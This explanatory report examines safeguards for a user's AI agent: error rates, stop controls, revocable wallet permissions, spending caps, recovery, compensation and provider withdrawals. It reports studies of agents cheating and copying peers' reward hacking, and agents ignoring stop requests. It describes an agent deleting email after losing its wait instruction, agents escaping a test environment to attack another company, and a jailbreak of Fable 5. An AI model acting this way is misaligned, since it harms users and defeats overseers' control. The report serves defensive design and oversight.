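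A run can include many actions, while $p$ is the chance that a single action is wrong. Gray Swan counts cheating, not honest mistakes such as paying Ruth's rent twice. The scenarios also aren't a sample of what Ruth asks her agent to do. The estimates are rough even for the test, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Some limits may apply only in service or only in a test. For the simulations in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the filters meant to block unauthorised attacks. It wanted to measure what the model would attempt, whereas $p$ covers only what gets past the limits. Tests can also miss cheating. AISI measured cheating with an automated monitor that may overlook some cases, so it treats the resulting rates as minimum estimates.

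The wording of the instructions can change the cheating rate several-fold. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

A failure rate measured on agents working alone could be far too low for agents that see each other's work, whose failures would also come in clusters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

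The test rates are still useful for choosing between models, but to estimate $p$, the operator would have to check a random sample of the agent's real actions, with its usual limits in place. If $n$ independent checks find no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about $3/n$. So 300 clean checks would support a claim that $p$ is under 1%. Getting below Buterin's 0.0024% boundary would take about 123,000 clean checks, and the checkers would have to be much better at spotting errors than the people in these studies.

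### When one mistake costs more than another

Buterin's model treats all failures alike, but an agent's errors vary widely in severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. It rates 40.7% of them as involving no real damage and 3.4% as involving irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be used to calculate an error rate because the collection doesn't count the times agents worked properly.

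Let $W$ be the cost of a wrong action and $B$ the cost of blocking a right one. Review then reduces expected losses if

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{b}{c} \cdot \frac{B}{W}.$$

Suppose Ruth reviews as well as Yan's participants did, so that $b/c$ is about 0.099. If a mistaken sale of coins would cost her $3,000 and a missed sale $30, reviewing each sale herself is worthwhile if at least 0.1% of them would be wrong. If the agent pays her rent twice, the landlord returns the extra money and she loses perhaps $20 in overdraft charges, but if she blocks a correct payment, she owes an $80 late fee. Reviewing each rent payment is therefore worthwhile only if more than 28% of them would be wrong.

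This calculation assumes that a blocked payment stays blocked. If Ruth sees the refusal in time and can pay through her bank's own app, she loses a few minutes instead of $80. If those minutes are worth $1 to her, the threshold falls from 28% to 0.5%. An exit path therefore makes cautious review more worthwhile, because the user can correct a mistaken refusal without the agent.

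## Stopping an agent and taking back its authority

The safety researcher in Yan's example was Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox, according to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit the model's limited memory. The shortened version left out her instruction to wait.

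The agent began clearing old mail. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue sent four messages from her phone, first asking what it was doing and then telling it to stop. It kept issuing commands, so she ran to the Mac mini and stopped it there. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails, and neither account includes the number she lost.

Yue's two safeguards, the instruction to wait and the order to stop, both relied on the model reading text and acting on it. Ending the program worked because it didn't depend on the model's response.

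### Why a stop command shouldn't depend on the agent

OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists phrases that abort a task when the user sends them as a separate message. They include all three orders Yue sent. By default, the software passes any other message to the model as guidance for the task in progress. "Stop deleting my mail" isn't on the list, so the model would still have to interpret it. To end a program the agent started in the background, the user has to ask the agent to do it.

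In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested how models respond to a request to halt. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, received the request while checking the health of a server, and they didn't stop in any of 40 runs. In the 20 runs where the request was part of the server's output, they never mentioned it. In the other 20, it was a message in the conversation, and they acknowledged it every time, but typically only after finishing the job. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs.

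In a second test with six models, the model stopped after receiving the notice in only 28 of 120 runs, and 20 of those were with Gemini. Munirathinam then added a separate program that watched for the notice and ended the run itself. It worked in all 120 runs, which was guaranteed because it never gave the model another turn. Newer models may comply more often, but a user can't know in advance whether a given model will comply in an emergency.

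Stop controls in the surrounding software can fail too. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks. In all six, an action already under way could take effect after the user had seen the task cancelled. Five can ask for approval before an action, but the request paused only its own branch of the work, so another action in the same step could go ahead before the user approved or rejected the request. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, all 577 actions that began in the same step as an approval request went ahead before the user answered.

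Those workflows show what the software allows, but not how often the fault occurs in use. When Khan connected real models to the framework and gave them tasks written to expose the fault, 215 of 1,200 runs let an action through. On a more realistic set of customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the fault didn't appear. Khan's fix is a gate outside the framework that holds each action until the user decides, but it protects only against actions that have to pass through it.

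Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain what each kind of stop can leave running:

| What the user does | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| Tells the model to stop | Anything, if the model carries on |
| Cancels the task | Actions under way, and tasks the agent has passed to other systems |
| Ends the program | Scheduled jobs, remote tasks and use of copied credentials |
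| Revokes the access token | Payments a service has already accepted, and use of other credentials obtained with the token |

Yue could reach the machine that ran her agent, but Ruth's agent runs on its company's servers, so the last place where she can stop it herself is the underlying service, such as her bank, wallet or insurer. That service has to be able to reject the agent's next request even if neither the agent nor its company knows that she has withdrawn permission.

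Many AI systems have no effective stop of any kind. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models to classify roughly 1,400 incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 he kept. Where someone could in principle have stopped an agent but didn't, they usually lacked the technical means, not the legal authority. Only seven of the 40 laws and other governance documents he examined contain binding requirements for stopping AI.

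### Delegated authority in a smart account

A smart wallet can enforce a stop without the agent's help because a contract checks every payment. Ruth keeps the root key, which can do anything with the account, and gives the agent a limited key. Two proposed Ethereum standards divide up the process. Isailovic, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7715*, describe how software asks a wallet for permission. Ethereum's *ERC-7710*, by McPeck, Finlay and colleagues (2024), covers how the software then uses it. Together they work roughly like this:

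1. The agent company creates a separate account for the agent, with its own key. In MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)*, the documentation for one wallet that offers this, the agent's account contains no tokens.
2. The agent's software asks Ruth's wallet for a permission. The request names the agent's account, what it may do and when the permission expires. MetaMask gives the example of spending 10 USDC a day to buy ether over the course of a month.
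3. The wallet shows Ruth the request in readable form. She can approve it, reject it or, if the request allows changes, adjust the amount.
4. To make a payment, the agent sends the permission and the proposed payment to a contract known as a delegation manager.
5. The delegation manager checks the permission and any limits on amount, recipient and date. If the payment passes, the manager has Ruth's account make it.
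6. To revoke the permission, Ruth uses her root key to cancel it on the blockchain. The delegation manager then rejects whatever the agent sends next.

ERC-7710 standardises only the call to the delegation manager. It leaves the limits and the method of revocation to whoever builds the manager, so two wallets could both follow the standard even if only one let Ruth revoke permissions without its maker's app. ERC-7715 adds a way to list every permission users haven't yet revoked, which helps if they have forgotten one. Isailovic and colleagues acknowledge that users have to trust their wallet software to enforce the limits.

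Revocation is a transaction, so it costs a fee and has to reach the chain. If Ruth's account is on a rollup and the sequencer censors her, the sequencer could keep processing the agent's payments while her revocation waits for forced inclusion. An expiry date avoids this problem because it takes effect without a transaction.

*ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), one of two newer standards specifically for agents, requires a wallet to check each action against a policy the owner has registered. The policy lists the allowed actions and contracts, the largest permitted transaction, and start and end dates. A daily limit is optional, and without one an agent could empty the account through many payments that each stay under the maximum. The limits are in ether, so a wallet that checked only the ether figure would miss a transfer of another token, which sends no ether and specifies the amount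 in its data.

*ERC-8199* (Kim, 2026) instead gives the agent a separate wallet. Ruth moves a fixed sum into it, and the agent has no access to her main account. She can remove the agent's key or withdraw everything. Kim recommends that the owner always keep this access but doesn't require it, so a wallet could follow the standard and still lock her out. Users would need to check for this before funding the wallet.

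ERC-8196 had reached final status by November 2026, so its text is settled, but this doesn't mean many wallets use it. The other three were still drafts in April.

### Ordinary accounts, and an agent with the only key

Banks and shops use less precise tools. An access token lets an agent use an account without the user's password. A virtual card is an extra card number with its own limits, which the user can freeze without replacing her main card. A payment mandate is a standing permission for a named business to collect money on agreed terms. The details vary between providers, but the main differences are:

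| | What Ruth can usually limit | Where she revokes it | What may still go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | The kinds of action, but often not the amount | The bank or service that issued it | Instructions the service has already accepted |
| Virtual card | Amount, expiry and sometimes the shop | The card issuer | Purchases that the issuer has approved but not yet settled |
| Payment mandate | The payee, and sometimes the amount and dates | Her bank | A collection already in progress |
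| Smart-account permission | Whatever the contract can check | The contract, with her root key | Payments that reach the chain first |
| The account's only key | Nothing | Nowhere | Everything |

A virtual card suits shopping, but many landlords don't take cards. A mandate that names the landlord suits rent because, even if the agent pays twice, the money goes to someone Ruth knows. But cancelling a mandate can be slow. US rules give customers the right to stop a recurring electronic payment if they notify the bank at least three business days beforehand. If Ruth notices a mistake the day before her rent is due, she may be too late to use that right.

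If an agent holds the only key to Ruth's account, she cannot revoke its authority. Algithami describes a private key as a bearer asset rather than a revocable permission, because whoever has the key controls the money. Ruth can only ask the agent to return her coins, unless she has a copy of the key. Then she can move the coins to a new account herself, but she has to do it before the agent or a thief moves them. A company that offers to "manage" a user's key should therefore have to show that the user has a separate root key and can use it without the company.

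### How much an agent can spend before it loses access

A spending cap limits the damage an agent can do before someone notices a fault and revokes its permission. *APEX* (2026), a design for payments by agents, proves that if the system checks the budget before completing any payment, total spending in one budget period can't exceed the cap, even if an attacker controls the requests.

A fault can last for several periods, though. Let $C$ be the cap for each period, $w$ the length of a period, and $t$ the time from the first wrong payment until revocation takes effect. If the cap resets at fixed times, the fault can touch at most $\lceil t/w \rceil + 1$ periods, where the brackets mean rounding up. With a balance of $B$ within the agent's reach, the largest possible loss is

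$$L = \min\big(B,\; C\,(\lceil t/w \rceil + 1)\big).$$

Suppose Ruth's trading agent may spend $100 a day and the cap resets at midnight. She takes two days to notice a fault and six hours to revoke the permission, so $t$ is 54 hours. If the fault starts at 11 p.m. on Monday, the revocation takes effect at 5 a.m. on Thursday. Those 54 hours include parts of four daily periods, so the agent can spend up to $400. If the fault started before 6 p.m. on Monday, it would fall within three periods and the agent could spend at most $300.

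Most of this loss comes from slow detection. If Ruth could revoke instantly but still took two days to notice, the limit would fall only to $300. If she noticed within an hour but still took six hours to revoke, it would fall to $200.

Ruth's possible loss also depends on how the cap is designed. A rolling cap of $100 limits spending in any 24-hour period, so the agent could spend $100 at the start, after 24 hours and after 48 hours, for a total of $300. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, combines rolling daily, weekly and monthly limits. Adding a weekly limit of $250 would reduce Ruth's possible loss to $250. Giving the agent a separate wallet with only $150 in it would reduce the possible loss to $150, however long she took to notice, as long as the wallet wasn't refilled automatically.

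A second agent with its own $100 cap doubles the possible loss to $800. The same thing can happen with one agent if each task has its own budget. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that a task budget limits spending on that task, including by any helpers the agent brings in, but not the total across tasks. To limit the total, the user needs one rolling budget that covers all tasks.

A shared budget must also handle requests that arrive together. If $100 remains and two agents each ask for $80, a system that checks both requests before recording either could approve $160. AESP prevents this by checking and reserving the money in a single step. In *Concordat* (2026), a tool for coordinating agents, when one agent hands work to another, the second agent's allowance comes out of the first agent's. A bug in the code that enforces a cap can defeat it. An early version of Concordat accepted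 negative amounts, so handing over an allowance of minus $50 would have raised the first agent's budget by $50. Its developers have fixed the bug.

The calculation is also correct only if the cap counts every loss the agent can cause. Borrowing to trade can create losses much larger than the amount the agent spends. A false statement to Ruth's insurer costs nothing to send and could lose her the whole claim. *Access Control for Agentic AI* points out that revocation can't unsend information, so it can't help with that either.

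### Why agent failures are hard to notice

A contract can detect that a rollup proposer has stopped posting by checking how long ago the last state root arrived. An AI agent that fails may keep acting, so a similar check could miss the failure. A wrong payment looks much like a right one in the bank's records, and nobody can tell them apart without knowing what the user asked for.

Even operators can be slow to recognise what their own agents have done. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If Ruth's agent failed less dramatically, she would have little reason to expect the company running it to notice before she did.

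Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitors that can halt an agent or alert a person. They are most useful when mistakes would be serious or irreversible, or when the agent can choose its own tools and keep memories between sessions. The report counts both sent messages and financial transactions as irreversible, so a letter to Ruth's insurer needs checking as much as a payment does. It warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm users or miss critical failures.

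False alarms are a problem even for a good monitor, because most actions are correct. A monitor as good as Anthropic's automated reviewer would raise about four false alarms in every 1,000 actions. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, only about 17% of its alarms would be real, and Ruth might soon start dismissing them.

Ruth can get better information from the underlying services. A bank alert about every payment to a new recipient doesn't depend on the agent's report of its work, and it reaches her even when the agent company is offline. She would still have to read the alert, and she wouldn't get one for a wrong payment to a familiar recipient.

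Short-lived permissions limit how long an unnoticed fault can last. If Ruth has to renew a $100-a-day permission every week, a fault can affect at most eight calendar days and cost at most $800. As with the time limit on a rollup, nobody has to detect a failure, because the agent's authority ends if she does nothing. But the agent also stops if illness or travel keeps her from renewing. She might therefore choose a one-week permission for trading and a one-year permission for rent payments that can go only to her landlord.

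### What happens to half-finished tasks

Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause harm. If Ruth's agent is stopped after selling one coin but before buying another, she may miss a rise in the second coin's price. If it is stopped after uploading half the documents for her claim, the insurer may treat the claim as incomplete. The EU's AI Act requires that people can halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but Perez notes that laws rarely specify what counts as one.

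The user also needs to know what the agent has left behind. Zhu and Wang's proposed method first prevents anyone from issuing new permissions under the old authority. Each service then blocks further actions under that authority and accounts for everything it had already accepted. Tasks with a separate, valid permission can continue, so Ruth could stop the trading without abandoning her insurance claim.

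In their tests, which used no real providers, a scheduled action went through in all three runs without a block at the service, and the service rejected it in the four runs with one. The method gives one of three results: stopped, not stopped or unknown. The result is "unknown" when the service can't report what it has accepted, and waiting longer doesn't change that to "stopped".

If Ruth takes "unknown" to mean that her rent payment failed, she may pay twice. Software can also repeat a completed action. Khan found that when an agent resumed after an approval, one framework repeated actions completed earlier in the same step, in both its Python and JavaScript versions. Three other frameworks kept a record of finished work and did not repeat it.

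A common way to prevent duplicate payments is to give every attempt at the same payment one reference number, so that the service can recognise a repeat. APEX does this, and in its tests all ten repeated requests returned the original payment token instead of creating another. But a bank that used the agent's reference number would still need a way to recognise Ruth's own payment as a repeat. Until banks offer this, she has to check for pending payments at the bank before paying by hand. She should also check for open orders at the exchange and ask the insurer what it has received, because the agent's task list may be wrong.

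### Recovering control of the account

If Ruth loses her root key, she can't revoke anything. In a study of key recovery for crypto accounts, Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State (2026) distinguish two remedies. One restores the old key, for example from a backup. The other moves control of the account to a new key, often with the approval of people or devices the user chose beforehand.

Restoring the old key gives Ruth access again, but it doesn't shut out an agent or thief who has a copy. Moving control to a new key can shut them out, if she also cancels any permissions that survive the change. However, the people who can approve a new key for Ruth could also take over her account if enough of them conspired or were tricked. If the agent company is one of the approvers and it fails, she may be unable to recover the account.

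Only three of the 77 systems in the study came with user research, so there is little evidence about how people cope with recovery in practice. A method that works in a prototype may be too difficult for someone who has just discovered a theft.

### Getting money back

In the United States, Regulation E limits customers' liability for unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts. But if a customer gives someone the means to access her account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. If this rule treats the agent company as that person, Ruth could have to pay for any mistakes the agent makes before she tells the bank, even if she has already disconnected it in the company's app.

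A contract can settle some of these questions in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a "legal kill switch", under which revoking an agent's authority also cancels the credentials of any agents working for it. The revocation document would set out the legal status of what the agent did before revocation and anything it attempts afterward. This can help decide who pays for the agent's later actions, but it can't physically stop the agent.

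Card disputes also may not cover an agent's mistakes. A US credit card customer can dispute a charge made by someone without authority, or one for goods the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If Ruth's agent orders the wrong pipe for her kitchen from an honest shop, neither ground clearly applies. She would probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, lets a person undo the effect of a mistake she makes while dealing with someone else's automated system. This applies only if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, and she must report it promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. The rule could help Ruth if she typed the wrong quantity into a shop's ordering system, but it doesn't clearly help if her own agent made the mistake.

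Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, writes that at present nobody has to repay a user whose agent makes an unauthorised bet and loses the money. This is too sweeping, since users have some rights over unauthorised transfers, but it is close to the truth for trades within an agent's permission. The article reports on a protocol published in April 2026, the Agentic Risk Standard, which would arrange compensation in advance. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, describe two versions:

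- For jobs that put only the agent's fee at risk, such as writing a report, a third party or contract holds the fee and releases it after someone confirms that the work meets the agreed standard.
- For jobs that give the agent access to the user's money, the user can also buy cover from an underwriter, which promises to repay specified losses. The underwriter may require the agent company to put up collateral first.

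Suppose Ruth gives an agent $10,000 to exchange for Canadian dollars, and it loses $4,000 on a bet she never authorised. If the company had put up $1,500 in collateral and the agreement covered this kind of failure, that money would go towards her claim and the underwriter would pay the other $2,500. The company doesn't control the collateral, so it can't spend it before she claims. She would still depend on whoever judges the claim and on the underwriter's ability to pay.

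The price of cover depends on how often agents fail. If there were a 1% chance of losing $4,000, the underwriter would have to charge at least $40 to break even, before its own costs. At a 5% chance, it would have to charge at least $200. Underwriters have little data to tell them which estimate is closer, and Hua and colleagues leave the pricing to them. The researchers test the protocol only in a simulation, where they set the risks themselves.

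## Keeping access when an AI provider withdraws or closes

An underwriter could repay Ruth for a bad trade, but it couldn't pay her rent or pursue her insurance claim if the agent disappeared. In 2026, a government order cut users off from two AI models overnight, one company retired a popular model with two weeks' notice, and another went bankrupt and put its users' accounts up for sale.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

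Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company disabled both models for every customer the same day, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

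The order didn't apply to American customers. They lost access because it took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't reliably check anyone's nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, customers who needed this kind of work already had substitutes, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout.

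Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers can have built much around it. Security teams using Mythos probably lost more. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told the outlet that companies had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before attackers had equally good tools. On 14 June, more than 100 technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban.

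Companies that had built the models into their own software had to find every place that used them. Each request to the provider names a model, and if the provider has disabled that model, the request fails unless the software has a fallback. Some software automatically uses the newest model, so a company could have depended on Fable 5 without choosing it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check model names, routing rules and fallback behaviour, and to record which substitute they used. It also warned that a substitute might need its own review before it handled customers' data. Neither the law firm nor Bloomberg Government gives figures for failed tasks or the cost of switching, so outsiders can't tell from these sources how well companies coped.

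Suppose Ruth's agent had run on Fable 5. If the agent had an automatic fallback to Opus 4.8, she might not have noticed the change. Otherwise, it would have stopped on a Friday evening, and any deadline from her insurer over the next two and a half weeks could have passed without a reply.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms had to wait longer, and Anthropic gave them no date.

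Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. During ordinary coding, the filter also blocks harmless requests more often than before. A company that had tested Fable 5 in June would therefore have needed to test it again in July.

### A retirement with two weeks' notice

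OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its stated reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users kept their chats and could continue them with newer models. But some were attached to the way GPT-4o answered, which an export of old chats can't reproduce.

The 15 days' notice was an improvement on August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o without notice as it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers after complaints. Anthropic promises developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, but that promise couldn't protect anyone from a government order with immediate effect.

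### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people create chatbot characters and talk to them. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. This US procedure lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts and property. The company is selling its assets under Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which can free a buyer from most earlier claims on those assets.

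Because the service kept running, users could still save their data. DeleteMe, a company that helps people remove personal information from the internet, describes an "Export data" option in the account settings. It warns that deleting an account permanently removes the user's chats and characters, so users need to export first. The export gives them a record of what a character wrote, but not the AI models that produced the writing, which are part of the sale.

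Users had little time to object. The company posted its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) on 5 November, with an objection deadline of 18 November and an auction on 1 December. Objectors had to give specific reasons in writing, file them with the court in Delaware and send copies to several sets of lawyers. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the company filed its signed contract with the leading bidder only on 16 November. That left two days to read 60 pages and object to the choice of bidder.

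Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI picked it. Its first offer was $10 million, and it won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that users' accounts, characters and chat histories will move to the buyer along with the platform, so that people can carry on without interruption. Accounts and data belonging to users under 18 won't move. The court still has to approve the sale at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around 31 December.

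Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia had asked the court to block the sale. The chats came from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Some users had discussed suicide or eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists. Constantin reports that the data also included the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it didn't sell personal information for money.

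The states' main complaint was that the buyer would have no duties to users. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, explains that it wouldn't have to honour requests to delete data, and Oregon's attorney general warned that it could sell the chats again. In October the states had set nine conditions for a sale, but the company's first draft contract included none of them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. Rijo also found that the November contract called for a court order to move the data without anyone's further consent, and that Character.AI's own privacy assurances would expire when the sale closed.

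Leaving minors' accounts out of the sale addresses one of the objections. For the others, the company offers only an assurance that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards. The court could still add binding conditions. It has ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to advise it on the sale, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

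Users who want to keep their characters and users who want their chats deleted need different things from this sale. Requiring each person's consent could mean that anyone who missed the email loses years of conversations, while requiring no consent would transfer the chats of people who never wanted a new owner. Moving every account but giving users an enforceable right to opt out would serve both groups. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the states asked in October for any buyer to honour opt-outs.

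The sale of an agent company would raise a further problem, because the company may have permission to use its customers' accounts. A buyer of the company behind Ruth's agent would get her claim file and perhaps a working connection to her bank. She would be wise to cancel that connection at the bank before the sale closed and grant a new one only if she trusted the buyer.

Ruth's coins could be at greater risk if the company held them for her. When the crypto lender Celsius went bankrupt, a US judge ruled in January 2023 that coins in its interest-bearing accounts belonged to Celsius, because customers had agreed to this in the terms of use. Those customers had to claim alongside other creditors. Ruth avoids this risk if she keeps her coins in an account whose root key she holds.

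### What a user can take to another provider

An agent that has worked for Ruth for a year consists of several parts, and some are much easier to move than others:

| Part | Can Ruth take it with her? |
|---|---|
| Conversations and files | Usually, through an export |
| Memory | Partly, by copying any notes the agent has saved about her |
| Instructions | Yes, by copying the text, though another model may follow it differently |
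| Credentials | No, each service has to issue new ones |
| Connections to services | No, she has to set them up and approve them again |
| The model's behaviour | No, unless the developer has published the model |

The main assistants all let users export their conversations, but the process can be slow or depend on a working account. Anthropic emails Claude users a download link that expires after 24 hours and works only if they are signed in. Users can't start the export from the phone app, and those on a company plan need an administrator to allow it. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to contact support if their export hasn't arrived after seven days, and it has a privacy portal for people who can't sign in. Meta provides its AI assistant's data as a web page or as JSON, which other software can read easily, but requires the account's password or access to its email address.

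An export can also include only what is still in the account. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* warns that deleted chats can't be restored. Ruth could rely less on exports by having her insurer send every letter to her own email address as well as to the agent.

Memory is harder to move than chats. ChatGPT and Claude both let users read the notes the assistant has saved about them, and Ruth could paste these into another assistant. But an assistant may also draw on old conversations without writing a note. For example, it might have learned from six months of small corrections that Ruth prefers to phone her insurer about money. A new assistant could miss this even after reading the exported chats.

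Credentials shouldn't be portable. If Ruth could download her agent's access token and give it to another company, a thief could do the same. A shared standard such as the Model Context Protocol lets different assistants connect to a service in the same way, so the new company doesn't have to build its own connection to her insurer. Ruth still has to approve the new agent, and the insurer has to accept it.

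That leaves the model's behaviour, which she can only test. She might give the new agent 30 tasks that the old one did correctly and compare the results. If it succeeds at all 30, she can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 10% of the time, by the $3/n$ rule discussed earlier. That may be enough assurance for drafting letters, but it is far too little for sending money.

### Choosing a substitute

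A second model from the same company is the easiest substitute to arrange, and it would have been enough in June 2026. It would not help if the company went bankrupt or suspended Ruth's account. Buying the same model through a cloud platform offers even less protection, since Fable 5 disappeared from those platforms too and came back to them later.

A second provider protects against more kinds of failure, but only to the extent that the two fail independently. Suppose each provider is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for less than one hour a year. If a shared cause, such as a common cloud company or government order, accounts for a tenth of each provider's downtime, the figure rises to about nine and a half hours. Two American providers could both receive an export directive, and a user would have no way to estimate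 how likely that is.

Ruth could use an open-weight model without depending on a provider. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. Once Ruth has a copy, the developer can't take it back or change how it behaves. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, usually publishes its models' weights. Its Kimi K2.7 is one of the models that Anthropic found could reproduce the work behind the June directive.

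Hardware is the main obstacle. A model with $N$ weights stored at $b$ bits each takes up

$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8}\ \text{bytes}.$$

At 4 bits per weight, a model with 30 billion weights needs 15 gigabytes of memory, plus some working space, so it can run on a powerful home computer. A model with a trillion weights needs 500 gigabytes, which is more than almost any home computer has, so most people use the largest open-weight models through a hosting company. But several companies can host the same model, so users can switch hosts and keep the same model, which they can't do if only the developer has the weights.

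Buterin described his attempt to do without a provider in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026). He warned readers not to copy his tools and assume that they were secure, and called the post a starting point, not a finished product. That warning, from one of Ethereum's founders, suggests that a local agent isn't yet a realistic fallback for most people. Running one would require Ruth to take over the operator's job, including security updates and protection against web pages that contain hidden instructions. She would still need her bank's permission to connect the agent.

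Direct access to the underlying service is less convenient than using an agent, but it doesn't depend on an AI model. For Ruth it means a bank login she has used recently, the landlord's account details, the root key to her coins, her insurance claim number, and the insurer's phone number. She needs to keep these somewhere other than the agent's account. If she paid the rent herself once or twice a year, she would find out whether the login still works while she has time to fix it.

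These substitutes suit different tasks. Paying the rent is simple and has a strict deadline, so the bank's app is the best fallback. The insurance claim involves a lot of reading and writing but not much money at each step, so a second assistant with a copy of the file could take it over. Ruth can usually stop trading and wait, as long as she has no loans or open positions that need attention.

### What European law guarantees

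Three EU laws deal with leaving a provider, and each would help Ruth in a different way if she lived in the EU.

| Law | In force for users since | Who has the right or duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 20 | 25 May 2018 | Any individual whose personal data a company processes by automated means, under a contract or with consent | A copy of the data in a machine-readable format |
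| Data Act, Chapter VI | 12 September 2025 | Customers of cloud and similar "data processing services" | Help with switching, and time to retrieve data |
| DORA | 17 January 2025 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Tested plans for leaving technology suppliers they rely on for important functions |

The GDPR clearly covers people who use AI agents. Its right to portability applies to personal data that a user "provided", which European regulators take to include records of what the user did as well as what they typed, but not conclusions the company drew about them. The user can ask for those conclusions under Article 15, the right of access, but the company doesn't have to supply them in a form that another agent can use. The company has a month to respond to either request and can extend this by two more months in complicated cases.

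The Data Act goes further, if it applies. A provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch, and then normally has 30 days to complete the switch. It must keep the service running during that time and let the customer retrieve data for at least another 30 days. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. The customer can also move to their own equipment, which could include a computer that runs an open-weight model.

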